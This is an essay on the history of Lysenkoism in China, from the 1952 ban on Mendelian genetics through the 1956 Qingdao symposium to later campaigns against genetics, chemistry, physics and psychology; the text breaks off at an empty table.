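# Lysenkoism in China, the 1956 Qingdao Genetics Symposium, and what they suggest about Chinese AI research

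## How Lysenko's biology became compulsory in China, 1948–1955

Lysenkoism was the doctrine of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes exist and taught that living things pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. The word also refers to the political campaign that enforced the doctrine, first in the Soviet Union and then among its allies. In 1952 the Chinese government banned Mendelian genetics, the ordinary science of heredity, in favour of Lysenko's teaching. A Party-sponsored symposium at Qingdao lifted the ban in August 1956, but political attacks on geneticists resumed within two years.

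Whether that history gives any reason to expect Communist Party ideology to distort Chinese research on artificial intelligence depends a good deal on the kind of control involved. A government can forbid a theory, punish or promote scientists, or restrict what a product may tell the public, and it can do any one of these without the others. In the genetics case, the Party forbade a theory and enforced the ban by making scientists' careers depend on giving the theory up.

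### Two accounts of heredity

Mendelian genetics goes back to the laws Gregor Mendel published in 1866. *Genetics* (1961), an article in *The China Quarterly*, summarizes the modern version: the hereditary material lies in the chromosomes of the reproductive cells, in separate units called genes. An organism has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes on one of the two at random. Training an organism does not change its genes. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan did much of the work linking genes to chromosomes, so Chinese opponents called the whole science "Morganism".

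Lysenko held that every particle of an organism takes part in heredity. He believed that these particles absorb influences from the environment and that offspring inherit the result, so a breeder can "train" a plant into a new hereditary form. His best-known technique was vernalization, which involves chilling winter wheat seeds and sowing them in spring. Chilling does shorten the growing period, but Lysenko also claimed that the change became hereditary. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) point out in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* that geneticists already knew this was false. Lysenko named his doctrine Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a famous fruit breeder who had just died and whose main ideas had nothing in common with it.

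The difference is easiest to see in blood groups. The population geneticist C. C. Li (Li Jingjun) used them as his example in Beijing when a Party colleague asked why he was so sure of Mendel, as he recalled in a 1989 interview printed in Chase (2012), in *Historical Note*. He named no particular groups, so the ABO groups are used here. The ABO gene comes in three versions, A, B and O, and each person has two copies of the gene. O shows only when both copies are O, while A and B both show when they occur together. A person of group A is therefore AA or AO, a person of group B is BB or BO, a person of group AB is always AB, and a person of group O is always OO.

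Suppose the father is AB and the mother is O. He passes on A half the time and B half the time. She can only pass on O. Each child is then AO or BO, which is to say group A or group B with even odds, and no child has the blood group of either parent. Other couples work out the same way:

| Parents | Possible children | Impossible children |
|---|---|---|
| O and O | O | A, B, AB |
| AB and O | A (1/2), B (1/2) | AB, O |
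| AB and AB | A (1/4), AB (1/2), B (1/4) | O |
| A and A (both AO) | A (3/4), O (1/4) | B, AB |
| A and B (AO and BO) | A, B, AB, O (1/4 each) | none |

If the AB man's wife has a child of group O, he is not the father, barring very rare genetic exceptions. Li told his colleague that he would be willing to say so to a husband's face. "This is a very serious accusation," he recalled, but he had "this much confidence in Mendelian Law". Lysenko's doctrine has no equivalent of the right-hand column. If heredity absorbs whatever the environment supplies, it is hard to see why any blood group would be impossible for a child.

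### Lysenko's monopoly in the Soviet Union

Stalin's forced collectivization had wrecked Soviet farming, and the government wanted results quickly. Lysenko rose by promising new crop varieties in two or three years, when geneticists offered them in four to five. The authorities ordered vernalization on a large scale in 1931. By 1935, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, it had proved impractically laborious and sometimes harmful, because it lowered germination. Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies, an explanation that suited Stalin. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

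Even so, Soviet schools and institutes went on teaching genetics until a meeting of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in Moscow, from 31 July to 7 August 1948, put an end to it. Stalin had personally gone over Lysenko's speech for the meeting, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko (1948), in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, told the hall that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it", and the audience stood and applauded. After that, nobody could treat it as a disagreement among biologists. The Academy of Science of the USSR's *Michurinist Biology* (1948), a decree of 26 August, removed senior biologists from their posts and abolished a laboratory of cytogenetics, the study of chromosomes. That autumn 127 Soviet teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their jobs.

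### The doctrine reaches Beijing

Michurinist biology came to China in the same year, before the Communists had won the civil war. Two propaganda bodies exported it: the Sino-Soviet Friendship Association and VOKS, the Soviet agency for cultural relations abroad. After 1949 China's Ministry of Agriculture promoted it through translations, pamphlets and tours by Soviet speakers. A group of agriculturalists under Le Tianyu (Luo Tianyu in some English sources), a veteran Party official, managed the campaign. C. C. Li remembered the Soviet visitors giving orders, including one to plant cotton close together, which produced "a lot of leaves, no cotton".

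The campaign spread widely among farmers and officials, but in its first years it barely touched university biology or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The exception was Beijing Agricultural University, where Le ran both the administration and the Party committee. The university was formed by merging three colleges, one of them Communist. Hu Huakai 胡化凯 (2020) describes what Le did there in *破而不立，欲速不达*, a history of three decades of political campaigns against scientific theories in China. Le held that Mendelian genetics was a pseudoscience serving the bourgeoisie and that an agricultural college under the new government should not keep any of it. He opened an elective in Michurinist genetics to the whole university and stopped the existing genetics courses and related subjects. Geneticists who had studied abroad were called reactionaries, idealists and fascist agents, and some had to stop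 work.

Li was the obvious target. He had a doctorate from Cornell, had published a textbook of population genetics in 1948, headed the agronomy department and directed the experimental farm. He had also translated Lysenko's *Heredity and Its Variability* into Chinese. Xia, Tian and colleagues (2018) report in *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* that in the first half of 1949 he told meetings of teachers and students that Lysenkoism was "completely unscientific". Lysenko's followers replied that genetics, field-trial design and biostatistics were counter-revolutionary. The university banned all of Li's courses, and he resigned his posts.

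Li recalled that the isolation was the worst part. Colleagues under the same roof could not speak to him. He thought the Party chose one person to attack because there were too many geneticists to attack at once, and because the rest would fall silent if it broke him. This is Li's own view of his persecutors, given forty years later, but it fits what happened next. The university sent an associate professor of veterinary science named Chang, a Party member who knew some genetics, to talk to him over a pot of tea. Chang told Li that the trouble would stop if he recanted. During this visit Chang asked about Mendel's ratios and got the answer about blood groups. He left after midnight, saying the case was almost hopeless.

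Li decided to leave and told his wife two days beforehand. His mother was in hospital in Shanghai, which gave him a reason to travel that nobody would question. The couple packed nothing, leaving behind the curtains, the books and a large bag of rice so that the house would look as if they were coming back. They left Beijing on 8 March 1950, according to Xia and colleagues. From Shanghai they went to Canton and crossed into Hong Kong, and about a week later agents searched his parents' house from basement to attic. Li received letters promising that he could return to work as if nothing had happened. He went instead to the United States, where he later became president of the American Society of Human Genetics.

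### The ban of 1952

Li's flight embarrassed the government abroad, and Mao Zedong and other leaders took notice. The central authorities sent investigators to the university and, in March 1951, stripped Le of his Party and administrative posts there.

The criticism of Le did not help genetics, because the leadership objected to his behaviour and not to his beliefs. Officials and the Academy of Sciences held three meetings to discuss his errors, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published the conclusions on 29 June 1952 under a headline calling for struggle to uphold the Michurinist direction in biology. The article accused Le of acting like an academic warlord, of dogmatism and of un-Marxist tendencies, and said he had seriously harmed the country's science. It also said that the influence of Morganism on the old biology needed further systematic criticism.

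The second half became policy within weeks. In July 1952 the Ministry of Education called a meeting of the heads of the country's agricultural colleges, which abolished the courses named "Genetics" and "Breeding" and replaced them with "Darwinism" and a course on Michurinist genetics, breeding and seed production. Hu Huakai writes that from that autumn, universities throughout the country stopped teaching Mendelian genetics and all research guided by it ended. Secondary schools got new biology textbooks modelled on Soviet ones.

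Plant breeding suffered as well as teaching, and several colleges and institutes had to stop hybrid breeding programmes midway. To make hybrid maize, a breeder fertilizes plants with their own pollen for several generations until each line breeds true, then crosses two of these lines to get a vigorous first generation. The inbred lines are expected to be weak. Lysenko considered only this weakness, and held that inbreeding produced degenerate plants that a progressive agriculture had no use for. Breeders who followed him therefore could not create the inbred lines they needed to make hybrids.

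### Why the Party leadership backed it

The Central Committee expected Michurinist biology to raise farm output in time to help with China's first Five-Year Plan, which was about to begin and ran from 1953 to 1957. It saw no practical value in Western genetics. The prospect of bigger harvests was attractive in a poor and mostly rural country. *Soviet Biology*, the English text of Lysenko's 1948 report, opens with the same practical argument, claiming that agronomy becomes more effective as biology uncovers more of the laws of life (Lysenko, 1950).

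The evidence that genetics had "no practical value" was bad, though. At the 1948 meeting, the physiologist Boris Zavadovskii had already reminded the audience that Soviet farmers were sowing millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. In China, the contrary evidence came later, from the work of Li Jingxiong, a maize breeder at Beijing Agricultural University. Chase, an American maize breeder who had shared an office with Li at Cornell, credits Li's hybrids with feeding about 100 million people.

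Many Chinese writers of the time believed that Soviet science had advanced so quickly because Soviet philosophers and Party officials had purged it of bourgeois ideas, so the purges seemed worth copying. Lysenko also had a philosophical argument. Marxists use "idealist" for any view that puts ideas before matter, and in 1948 Lysenko had called belief in a special hereditary substance idealist and the inheritance of acquired traits materialist. This was odd, since a gene is a piece of matter, but the class label meant that even an official who knew no biology could tell which side he was supposed to take. Chinese journals used the same label in the same years against quantum mechanics and a theory of chemical bonding, but neither physics nor chemistry was shut down.

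The harvest seems to have influenced the timing of the ban more than the other motive did, since the ban came just before the Plan. The two motives are hard to separate fully, because the leadership's belief in the harvests rested largely on Soviet reports.

### Renouncing the gene

The ban coincided with the last months of "thought reform", a campaign that ran from autumn 1951 to autumn 1952 and required intellectuals to criticize their own bourgeois ideas in public. Scientists had to criticize their scientific work as well. *1952年的《科學通報》* (Gou Wenzeng 勾文增 and Hu Huakai, 2005) examines the 1952 volume of *Kexue tongbao* (Science Bulletin), the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In January the *People's Daily* attacked the journal for staying out of politics, and the Academy re-edited the year's first issue in response. By the summer the journal was printing confessions by geneticists.

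The most prominent self-criticism came from Tan Jiazhen, the leading Chinese student of the Morgan school, whom English sources call C. C. Tan. Fu (2018), in *Chia-Chen Tan and genetics in modern China*, traces Tan's connection with Morgan to his master's research on ladybirds, which his teacher, one of Morgan's doctoral students, had recommended to Morgan. In 1952 Tan wrote that Morgan's reactionary genetics had long poisoned him, and that it served imperialism and a handful of capitalists. He said he had promoted Michurinist biology on the surface while clinging to Morganism in his bones. He also admitted that he had looked for a "middle road" to reconcile the old genetics with the new, and that he had run experiments to prove Lysenko wrong.

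In that last case, a trained geneticist was apologizing, as if for a moral failing, for trying to prove a theory wrong, which is a large part of what experiments are for. Dai Songen, deputy director of an agricultural research institute in north China, went further. He declared that he ought to accept the new science whole, with no need to test it himself, and that a proper grasp of dialectical materialism, the official Marxist philosophy, would naturally lead him to see that the gene theory was false. Gou and Hu observe that scientists undergoing reform could not argue about the content of the Soviet criticisms and could only adopt the right attitude to them.

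It is unclear how many of the signatories believed what they signed. Li Jingxiong also published an article criticizing his own research in the national *Guangming Daily*, yet he kept inbreeding maize through the Lysenkoist years. C. C. Li, who was in America by then and can only have known this second-hand, said in the 1989 interview that Li Jingxiong simply "called it something else". Soviet breeders had done much the same. At the 1948 meeting, Pavel Luk'ianenko credited Michurinist biology for a rust-resistant wheat that he had bred by genetic methods. So the ban controlled what people taught and printed more completely than what they thought, or even what some of them planted. But it still closed genetics to students, and the field could not have lasted long without training new scientists.

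### The textbook of 1955

In 1955 Hu Xiansu, an eminent plant taxonomist who had already written a confession of more than ten thousand characters during thought reform, published a short textbook of plant classification. It gave a factual account of how Lysenko's doctrine had risen in the Soviet Union and of the dispute it had caused among scientists. Hu advised Chinese biologists to understand that dispute thoroughly, so that it would not lead them astray.

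Soviet experts working in China lodged a "serious protest". Various critics accused Hu of spreading idealism and opposing Michurin, and the authorities collected and destroyed most copies of the book.

By then, scientists could criticize Lysenko more freely in the Soviet Union itself. A Soviet botanical journal had printed criticism of his theory of species in 1952, with Stalin's permission, and other biological journals did the same after Stalin died in 1953. In 1955, the year of Hu's textbook, more than 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. Several of them headed the nuclear and space programmes.

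## The Qingdao symposium of August 1956

In April 1956, about six months after the campaign against Hu Xiansu's textbook, two senior Party leaders told the Politburo that Hu had been right to oppose Lysenko. The push to reconsider Lysenko's theories came largely from fellow Communists abroad.

### Criticism from Moscow and Berlin

Soviet criticism of Lysenko had been reaching Beijing for some time. Between 1954 and 1957 the Chinese Academy of Sciences published 21 volumes of translations from the Soviet debate on species. Lysenko claimed that members of the same species do not compete, and C. C. Li told Chase that this was the reasoning behind the disastrous Soviet advice on cotton. Chinese growers left two feet between plants and more than three feet between rows, but the visiting experts said the plants were "brothers" and did not need the space.

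In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, denounced Stalin's errors at the Soviet party's Twentieth Congress. Soviet journals then began to reassess the attacks on scientific theories, and the authorities cleared some of the scientists they had condemned.

East German biologists had never accepted Michurinist biology. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, almost the only researcher there who tried to demonstrate the inheritance of acquired traits was Georg Schneider, who worked on axolotls, a kind of salamander. The plant geneticist Hans Stubbe, in Halle, did the most to discredit the doctrine, while pretending to support it. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* recounts that Stubbe said Lysenko was bound to be correct and the rest of the world merely needed more facts to be convinced. He and his colleagues then repeated the Lysenkoist experiments under careful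 controls, and the results were consistently the opposite of what the doctrine predicted.

Without such controls, a breeder could mistake selection for a new hereditary change. For example, he might sow a sack of winter wheat in spring and find that only a few plants ripen. If he sowed their seed the following spring and nearly all of it ripened, he might conclude that he had trained the wheat into a new hereditary form. But if the sack had contained a few stray grains of spring wheat, he would only have selected them. To rule this out, he would have to start from a single pure line and grow the descendants of untreated plants alongside those of the treated ones.

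### Mao's note and the Politburo

In March 1956 Kang Sheng, a senior Chinese Party leader, went to East Berlin for the ruling party's congress and talked with Kurt Hager, its head of propaganda. According to Hu Huakai, Hager disagreed with the Soviet condemnation of Mendel and of Rudolf Virchow, the nineteenth-century German pathologist whose cell theory Soviet ideologists had rejected. Hager said that Soviet science had good things to teach, but that nobody should treat every sentence of it as sacred.

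Kang sent the record of the talk to the Central Committee. Mao wrote on it that the item deserved attention and that the Propaganda Department should discuss the problem. Zhou Enlai, the premier, told the Department and the Academy of Sciences to look into the facts.

C. C. Li believed that a Party inquiry into genetics had helped to change Mao's mind. The people who worked on it included Yu Guangyuan, who ran the Department's science division, and Li Peishan, a former biochemistry student who later wrote a history of the Qingdao meeting. Neither was a geneticist, but they had access to the Soviet literature, and by C. C. Li's account they read both sides and saw that "there is no comparison". He knew this only second-hand and admitted that the inquiry's report was hard to find. Still, his explanation of why Party members had to do the work is persuasive. He said that if he had made the case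 to Mao himself, Mao would probably have called him an American spy. Hu Xiansu had warned biologists about Lysenko in 1955, and his book was suppressed as a result.

The Politburo took up the matter at an enlarged meeting in late April. On the 25th Mao said in a speech on China's path to socialism that China should learn whatever was truly good in other countries but should not copy it mechanically. On the 27th Lu Dingyi, head of the Propaganda Department, argued for separating political questions from scholarly, artistic and technical ones. He said that natural science develops by its own laws and that it was a mistake to label it "capitalist" or "feudal". In this discussion Lu and Kang both endorsed Hu Xiansu's opposition to Lysenko, and Mao interrupted several times to agree. The next day Mao proposed "let a hundred flowers blossom, a hundred schools of thought contend" as the Party's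 policy, and told the meeting not to use one kind of scholarship to crush all the others.

Zhou was more careful than Lu and Kang, who had already given their verdict. On 1 May he told the Academy's leaders to first study Lysenko's doctrine as science and find out which parts were right, then do the same for the theories Lysenko had rejected, and then examine Hu's criticism. If Lysenko turned out to be wrong, he said, China had no reason to defend him and should admit its mistake to Hu.

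### Lu Dingyi's speech

Lu presented the policy to an audience of scientists, doctors, writers and artists on 26 May, in the leadership compound in Beijing. Mao went over the text before the *People's Daily* printed it on 13 June. In the official English translation, *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom, a Hundred Schools of Thought Contend!* (Lu, 1964), Lu says that "natural science itself has no class character". He says it is wrong to call Michurin's theory socialist or the principles of Mendel and Morgan capitalist, and adds, "We must not believe such stuff."

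Lu went further than removing the label, saying that under the new policy a citizen could argue for idealism as well as materialism, because "administrative measures will get us nowhere" in a contest of ideas. Even an official who still thought genes were idealist therefore no longer had grounds to ban their study. Lu also said that a scholar in the minority could keep his opinion, and that nobody had to publish a correction of views he still held. Tan Jiazhen and Dai Songen had published such corrections in the Academy's journal four years earlier.

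The speech also set limits on the new freedom. Lu said that counter-revolutionaries would get none of it and that "for them we have only dictatorship". He used the term for more than spies and saboteurs. His chief example was Hu Feng, a literary critic charged partly with attacking the Party in his essays. Lu added that the search for hidden counter-revolutionaries was unfinished in some organizations, although "well over 90 per cent" of the people in them were decent.

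Scientists who were not counter-revolutionaries still had to answer for their politics. Lu said that some had "blindly worshipped the United States" and others had tended to be "non-political", and that it was "right and proper" to criticize both. Geneticists were very vulnerable to these criticisms. Tan, Li Jingxiong and many of their colleagues had trained in America, and a geneticist who only wanted to get on with his research could easily seem non-political. Under the policy Lu described, the Party gave up its control of scientific theories but kept its control of scientists. A geneticist could now defend the gene in public, but his safety in doing so depended on how the Party judged his politics.

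Lu also warned against the opposite error of denying that Michurin's theories were important. He said some people did this because they were politically opposed to the Soviet Union, and others because they belonged to a rival school and would not "yield an inch". This made it risky to attack Michurinist biology too hard, because critics could not be sure which motive officials would attribute to them.

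### Why the Party changed course

Of the causes, Lysenko's loss of standing abroad is the best documented, because Mao wrote his note on a report of a foreign Communist's views on Mendel. It also explains the timing of the change, but not its scope. The leadership could have quietly restored genetics, but instead it announced a policy for all scholarship. Beijing was also not simply following Moscow, since Lysenko went on to regain favour there under Khrushchev.

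Worry about depending on Soviet experts explains more of this. Alice Chase's thesis, *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (1993), describes Chinese doubts about the quality of Soviet advice in several fields, including genetics. The Central Committee had also begun to see that it was wasting its own experts, many of them trained in the West. Scientists were then drawing up a twelve-year research plan, and Lu called open debate "an important guarantee of success" for it. The leadership mainly wanted practical results, much as it had in 1952, when it expected to get them by copying the Soviet Union.

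C. C. Li's flight in 1950 is a weaker explanation for the reversal. Xia and colleagues, writing in his memory, suggest that his departure may have "saved" genetics in China by alarming the top leadership into acting. The leaders were alarmed, but they responded by dismissing Le Tianyu and then, in 1952, banning genetics altogether. Li said that Mao knew his story and wanted to know why a scientist would leave over a disagreement about heredity. If so, the case may have helped to keep genetics in Mao's mind, and it may be one reason the Party tried its new policy on genetics before other sciences, but it can hardly have caused a reversal six years later.

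### The meeting

The Propaganda Department and the Academy of Sciences held the symposium in August 1956 in Qingdao, a port in Shandong province. They invited the main scholars of both schools, and most of them came. C. C. Li, who was by then working in Pittsburgh, knew the debates from the published proceedings, which he reviewed for an American journal. He noticed, however, that several prominent geneticists and the Lysenkoists' leader were missing.

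Yu Guangyuan, speaking for the Party, said that people should stop labeling the Morgan school idealist, "from this meeting, from today". He then announced that the Party had decided to pass no resolutions on scholarly questions and to let scientists discuss them among themselves. The Party would therefore endorse neither side, whereas at the Moscow meeting of 1948 Lysenko had ended the argument by revealing that the Soviet Central Committee had approved his report.

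Each school then explained its position on where heredity resides and whether the environment can change it. Li Ruqi (Ju-Chi Li in English sources), a professor at Peking University, was among those who answered the attacks on the Morgan school. Zhang (2017), in *Professor Ju-Chi Li, one of the pioneers and founders of modern genetics*, describes him as the first Chinese student to earn a doctorate in Morgan's laboratory. Tan had written his master's dissertation under Li.

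Li Ruqi's doctoral research, on how abnormal chromosomes affected the development of fruit flies, bears directly on the dispute. If every particle of the body took an equal part in heredity, a fault in a chromosome should matter no more than an equal fault elsewhere in the cell. But geneticists could point to specific defects that were inherited with specific chromosomes. A Michurinist could reply that chromosomes were one part of the organism among many and that breeders had seen trained plants pass on their training. The argument then returned to whether anyone had run those trials with proper controls.

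The two sides also argued about philosophy. Some speakers said that a scientist who studied Leninism would choose better experimental material and methods. Lu had not ruled this out in his speech. He had told officials to stop labelling theories, but he still called Marxism-Leninism "truth that is everywhere applicable" and urged scientists to study it.

### Half a gene

The sharpest exchange C. C. Li found in the proceedings was between geneticists. Tan Jiazhen spoke several times, each time urging the two schools to come together. He said both were young and should learn from each other. In his 1952 confession, Tan had apologized for seeking a "middle road" between the old genetics and the new, but at Qingdao he could recommend one openly.

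Li Jingxiong, the maize breeder, disagreed with Tan. "You accept half of Lysenko and let them accept half of a gene?" he asked, according to C. C. Li's account to Chase. Li Jingxiong added that the natural sciences had only one language and one truth, and that although he did not want a fight, he could not see what Tan meant by compromise. Wu Zhongxian, an animal geneticist with an Edinburgh doctorate, agreed with him. C. C. Li had heard from Party sources that Wu would be the next target after himself, so Wu had reason to know how the Michurinists behaved when they were dominant.

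On the science, Li Jingxiong was right. Whether two parents of blood group O can have a child of group A is a yes-or-no question, and no position halfway between Mendel and Lysenko gives a sensible answer. Tan's proposal makes more sense as a way of living with the Michurinists. They had run the courses and the journals for four years, the Party had just declared them a legitimate school, and Lu had warned against refusing to make any concessions. A geneticist who wanted laboratories and students back would have to get them from institutions where Michurinists still worked. C. C. Li's retelling leaves it unclear whether Tan meant more than that. C. C. Li admired the two men who refused, and he told the story to support a prize nomination for one of them.

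The Hundred Schools policy did not require the sides to agree, so Li Jingxiong's refusal was as consistent with it as Tan's appeal. But Li's remark about one truth points to something odd in the arrangement. The Party had promised to leave the question to scientists while also telling them that both schools deserved respect. Left to themselves, geneticists would have judged Lysenko's doctrine by its experiments and probably dropped it.

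### What came back by the spring of 1957

Some efforts to make amends began before the symposium. On 1 July 1956 Zhu Kezhen, a vice-president of the Academy, visited Hu Xiansu at home. He told Hu that the public criticism of him in October 1955 had gone too far and that he hoped to see him at the symposium. Hu Huakai counts this private conversation as an apology.

After the symposium, geneticists could again teach Mendelian genetics, do research guided by it and publish the results. The argument continued in print, and the notes to *Genetics* list several 1957 articles on the physical basis of heredity in the Chinese journal *General Biology*, including one in the fifth issue of the year and a reply in the seventh.

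Mao took a personal interest. In February 1957 he told a state conference that many Party members treated intellectuals stiffly and interfered in scientific matters that they should have left alone. On 13 March he met a group of scientists, including Tan, and said that China had gone wrong in some of what it learned from the Soviet Union. He told them to get on with their work and not be afraid. He told Tan to get genetics research going and uphold the truth, and repeated that he should not be afraid, which suggests Mao knew the scientists were.

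On 29 April the *Guangming Daily* published an article by Li Ruqi, based on his Qingdao speech, on what genetics showed about the value of open debate. Mao had the *People's Daily* reprint it on 1 May and wrote an editor's note welcoming thorough criticism of mistakes. He also gave the article a new headline, which Zhang translates as "The Only Correct Way for the Development of Science", and made Li's own title, "Talking about a hundred schools contending from the standpoint of genetics", the subtitle.

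The Michurinists lost their monopoly but kept an equal place in teaching and research. When Chase toured China's maize regions in 1975, he found that the state was still supporting both schools.

The geneticists' new freedom was also insecure. They had it because, in Yu's words, the Party had decided, and they had no means of their own to hold the Party to its promise if it decided differently. They had not won this freedom by persuading the Michurinists, and the symposium did not rule on who was right.

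## Genetics and other sciences under political attack, 1957–1976

About ten weeks after Mao had the *People's Daily* reprint Li Ruqi's article on genetics, he drafted an order that put scientists at risk again. In May 1957 the Party had opened a "rectification" campaign and invited criticism of its conduct. It then turned on its critics in what became the Anti-Rightist Campaign. In the order, dated 9 July, Mao told officials to hit back at natural scientists for academic as well as political "attacks", provided the officials had their facts right.

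### From "rightists" to "white flags"

The campaign purged hundreds of thousands of intellectuals, mostly for what they had said about the Party. But scientists condemned for their politics soon had their research attacked too. Qian Weichang, a specialist in mechanics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was officially labelled a rightist in January 1958. Hu Huakai describes how Tsinghua then went through Qian's papers and printed more than a dozen hostile reviews in its own journal. The reviews blamed his research methods on an idealist world view.

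The leadership tried to limit the damage. A 1957 directive, cited in *AI in China* by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, called for firm protection of natural scientists with significant achievements, except in a few serious cases.

In the next campaign, officials took less account of achievement. In May 1958, on the eve of the Great Leap Forward, Mao urged the Party to plant "red flags" and pull out "white flags", meaning experts it judged politically unsound. Nobody defined the colours precisely, and local officials thought it safer to be too harsh than too lenient. At Wuhan University, inspectors found more than 7,000 "errors" in 20 chemistry courses. Over 800 were in the teaching of one professor, who held doctorates from three capitalist countries.

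Staff and students of the same university's biology department held seven mass meetings against Yu Xianjue, a geneticist who had studied in Morgan's laboratory in the United States. They attacked his American doctoral thesis, his teaching, and the speech he had given at Qingdao two years earlier at the Party's invitation.

Geneticists had published confessions in 1952, but this time some refused. Lu Huilin of Hunan Medical College had studied under Morgan in the 1920s and later translated his *The Theory of the Gene*. When the college told him to admit before several hundred students that his views were bourgeois, he replied that science could not work by command, and that he would give way to anyone who refuted Morgan. Pei Xinshu, at Hunan Agricultural College, faced about 20,000 wall posters and said that his critics were quoting him out of context. Hu Huakai partly credits Qingdao for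 their courage, which is plausible, since both men could now cite the Party's own policy.

A vice-minister of agriculture thought the Michurinists had lost at Qingdao, and he proposed a conference in 1959 to criticize Morgan's genetics and reverse that result. Other departments objected, and the conference never took place. Unlike in 1952, genetics now had defenders inside the government, so the attacks remained local and genetics was still legal.

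### Close planting

Chinese farms applied Lysenko's biology on a large scale in these years. The Great Leap Forward was Mao's attempt to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union. Officials had to promise enormous harvests, and close planting seemed to make them possible without extra land.

The method rested on Lysenko's claim that plants of one species do not compete with each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot of 1,000 wheat plants yields 20 grams of grain per plant, or 20 kilograms. If Lysenko was right, 3,000 plants on the same plot would yield 60 kilograms. But the plants share light, water and nutrients. If crowding cuts the yield to 5 grams per plant, the plot produces only 15 kilograms, and the farmer has sown three times as much seed, which people could have eaten. Planting a sparse crop somewhat more densely does raise the yield, so a cautious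 trial could look encouraging.

The Party already had evidence against the idea from the failed cotton that C. C. Li described to Chase, but the Qingdao symposium had not ruled on the Michurinists' farming advice.

The famine that followed killed an estimated thirty million people between 1960 and 1962, about one in twenty Chinese, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. It is uncertain how much close planting contributed. *What was the Great Leap Forward?* lists it alongside deep ploughing, which put seeds up to two metres down, and irrigation works built without qualified engineers. It says only that grain output fell short despite such methods, "or perhaps because of them". Liu and Wen argue in *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years* that the main cause was the communal dining halls, which took control of food away from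 farming households. Close planting probably made bad harvests worse, but this evidence does not show that Lysenkoism caused the famine.

### A second reprieve, and the Cultural Revolution

In December 1958 Zhou Enlai told officials that pulling out "white flags" among professors was wrong and had to stop at once. Hunan was still criticizing its professors in August 1960, when it sent the Propaganda Department two reports on the criticism. Lu Dingyi rebuked the colleges' leaders for ignoring the Hundred Schools policy. That December Lu's deputy went to Hunan and told officials to correct the attacks on genetics.

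The Politburo put the correction in writing on 6 July 1961, when it approved the Fourteen Articles, a set of rules for research institutes. They banned class labels in scientific discussion and said that a majority must not use its numbers to overrule a minority. A companion report went further, saying that science has no class character and that people should stop using phrases such as "bourgeois system of natural science". Kang Sheng, who had defended Hu Xiansu in 1956, objected that any "system" of science involves a world view, so one could not safely call it classless. The Party altered the passage before sending the report out, so the leadership could stop the labelling without agreeing that the labels were false.

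Genetics recovered under this truce. Tan Jiazhen headed an institute of genetics founded at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1961. For about five years, attacks on scientific theories were comparatively rare.

The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, ended all this. Liu Shaoqi had chaired the meeting that approved the Fourteen Articles, and Deng Xiaoping had called them the constitution of scientific work, so when both men fell from power, radicals denounced the Articles too. They labelled Tan a "reactionary academic authority" and forced him to appear at public denunciation meetings.

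The case against genetics had changed by then. In July 1966 Red Guards at a Beijing school put up a couplet declaring that a hero's son is a good man and a reactionary's son a bastard. When opinion turned against this "bloodline theory", people decided that genetics must be its scientific basis and attacked genetics too. In 1970 a Shanghai writing group published a volume on genetics for critics to use. It condemned both Michurin's school and Morgan's, but mainly Morgan's.

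Political hostility to geneticists outlasted Lysenko's doctrine. By the end of this period, the attackers had stopped denying the facts of genetics. In *评现代生物学中的还原论* (1976), a polemic against reducing life to physics and chemistry, Zhong Anhuan 钟安环 accepts the double helix and the role of nucleic acids in heredity but objects to the conclusions Western and Soviet biologists drew from them.

### Other sciences under the same Party

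Chemists got into political trouble over resonance, a theory that the American Linus Pauling developed. Benzene, for example, has a ring of six carbon atoms, and a chemist can draw its alternating single and double bonds in two ways. Neither drawing is right, because all six bonds are the same. Pauling treated the molecule as a blend of the two. Soviet critics called this idealist because the structures drawn do not exist. In autumn 1953 the Chinese Chemical Society agreed that teachers had to remove the theory's influence from their courses. In 1958 Wang Yide, a professor at Wuhan, condemned resonance in his lectures and taught the approved Russian alternative, but his students still accused him of spreading idealism.

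In quantum mechanics, the critics objected to the Copenhagen interpretation, Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg's account of what the theory means. They did not object to the equations, which universities continued to teach. The head of physics at Wuhan spent seven pages of his lecture notes attacking the interpretation as idealist, but in 1959 an inspection team found idealism in those pages as well.

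Psychology suffered more. A campaign against it in 1958 ended after a senior Party official, Hu Qiaomu, told psychologists that some of the criticisms were wrong. In October 1965 the radical writer Yao Wenyuan, using a pseudonym, attacked an experiment by Chen Li and Wang Ansheng. Yao argued that mental activity has a class character, so an experiment that leaves class out can only reach false conclusions. During the Cultural Revolution, universities dropped the subject as a "pseudoscience" and radicals smashed its laboratories. The Academy of Sciences lost its psychology institute in July 1970.

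The attack on relativity began with a schoolteacher from Hunan who came to Beijing in late 1967 with a theory of gravity. Young physicists at the Academy disputed it, but the Academy's new revolutionary leadership took his side and in March 1968 set up a study class to criticize Einstein. The class's first article argued that everything in the world changes, so the speed of light must change too. It also called an absolute speed limit politically reactionary, because it implied that nobody could surpass capitalism.

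Physicists also had one theory that Mao had encouraged. In August 1964 he told a group of philosophers that matter is infinitely divisible. From 1965 a Beijing group built a model in which protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called stratons, a name meant to suggest endless layers of matter. Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003), in *"Ideologically Correct" Science*, call this perhaps the only plausible Chinese case of a theory made to fit the ideology. But they point out that the model was compatible with the Western theory of quarks, which later absorbed it. They conclude that it was mostly "protective coloration", meaning ordinary research presented in official language.

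Ideological framing did not protect all of the straton physicists. Many of them had worked on the hydrogen bomb, but after 1966 some were criticised and could not present their model to foreign scientists in Beijing. The weapons programme kept its funding and went on using its physics, including the parts that critics elsewhere were calling idealist.

| Field | The theory | The scientists |
|---|---|---|
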